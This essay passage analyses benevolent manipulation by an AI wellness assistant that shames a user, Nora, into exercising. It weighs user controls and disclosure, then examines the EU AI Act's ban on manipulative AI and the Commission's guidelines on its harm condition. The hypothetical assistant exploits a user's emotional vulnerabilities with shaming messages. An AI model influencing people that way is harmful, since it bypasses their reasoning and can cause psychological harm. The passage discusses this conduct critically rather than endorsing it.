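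Better information also strengthens the case for advising people more than the case for manipulating them. If the program can predict which shaming message will get Nora out of the house, it can perhaps also predict which true and relevant fact would do it. As such systems become more capable, their makers can less often claim that no honest approach would have worked.

### Letting users choose

The company could partly answer several of the objections by letting each user set a goal, choose among facts, jokes and stern reminders, rule out topics such as family, and turn everything off with one button.

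It would help most with the spread of a single idea of the good, because Nora could choose walking while another user chose to spend more evenings with his brother. The company would still choose which goals to offer, decide what a goal like "be healthier" means, and set the defaults, which many people never change.

It would do less about power and very little about shared errors. If a million people freely choose to walk more, they could all injure themselves by following the same wrong figure. Nora also needs to choose the methods, because agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every way of reaching it.

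Giving users control can even make manipulation easier. Jongepier and Klenk observe that letting users correct the profiles that companies keep of them would make those profiles more accurate, which would help manipulators. When Nora rules out messages about her husband, she tells the company where she is vulnerable. So the company needs a rule that it may use her choices only to carry them out.

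Disclosure in the terms of use that the assistant "personalises motivational content" would hardly help Nora at six in the evening. A line under the message could do more, such as "We chose this because messages about family have got you walking before". Jongepier and Klenk also mention "friction", or interrupting people so that they stop and think. For example, the assistant could ask her once a week whether she still wants this sort of message.

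Such a line would help her notice the influence. But the company can't write one if it doesn't know why the program chose the message, and a line under a single message wouldn't reveal the pattern about anniversaries. To reveal the pattern, the company would have to publish figures on how it treats different groups, or let outsiders compile them. Being willing to defend the policy in public isn't enough if nobody outside the company knows what the policy is.

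Some developers have published rules against manipulation. For instance, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models limits them to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence, sound argument, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant.

### The harm condition in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

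1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would have.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else.

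The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how lawmakers expanded the proposed ban from subliminal techniques alone to manipulative and deceptive ones, and to effects that nobody intended. So the company couldn't defend itself by saying that none of its staff thought of using shame. But the final text still requires significant harm, which leaves much benevolent manipulation outside the ban.

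The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward a healthier life and away from habits such as smoking. Giving up these habits may cause some discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers this temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the long-term health benefit. It concludes that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, so the Act's ban doesn't apply.

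This is striking because subliminal influence is the standard example of bypassing someone's reasoning, and the Commission doesn't say that the smokers agreed to it. In another example, a system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language, and the Commission says this isn't manipulative if the system operates openly and users freely consent. The exemption in the smoking case seems to rest on the lack of harm rather than on consent.

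Impairing a smoker's decision does not seem to be a significant harm in itself. The third condition already requires an impaired decision, so the fourth condition, which requires significant harm, would add almost nothing if impairment were enough. The Commission says the ban is partly meant to protect autonomy and dignity, but the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic.

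Nora's assistant could still fall under the ban. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively, without rest or water. If the company could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and hasn't taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even if the company meant no harm. Shame that made Nora seriously depressed might count too, because the Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time. If the shame only spoils her evenings while her blood pressure improves, the company is probably safe under this article.

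The article has no exception for manipulation that benefits other people. If a charity's chatbot deceives a pensioner into giving away her savings, her financial loss could be enough for the ban to apply, even if the charity spends the money extremely well.

The condition deals less well with scale. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but also says the effect on individuals should always be significant. A company that mildly humiliates 400,000 people therefore seems to escape, however great the total humiliation.

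The phrase "reasonably likely" raises a problem when many people are exposed to the same error. If a million independent errors each had a 5 per cent chance of seriously injuring somebody, it would be practically certain that some people would be hurt. If one shared error had a 5 per cent chance of seriously injuring all million people, there would be a 95 per cent chance that nobody would be hurt. A court that asked only whether harm to someone was likely might therefore treat the more catastrophic risk more leniently. It could avoid this by considering the severity of the harm as well as its probability. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the question and aren't binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

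The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but apparently left the harm condition for manipulation unchanged. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, describes two new prohibitions in Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. They concern child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who haven't consented, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

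There is a case for keeping that condition. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. Many wrongs between people, such as lying to a friend about her other friends, aren't illegal, and few people think they should be.

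Benevolent manipulation that escapes the ban can still be unlawful. The company needs a legal basis for using Nora's personal data, and other EU laws restrict deceptive design on online platforms. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices even if they cause no significant harm. It could well apply if the assistant shamed Nora into renewing her subscription, but it is less likely to apply if the manipulation only got her to go for a walk.
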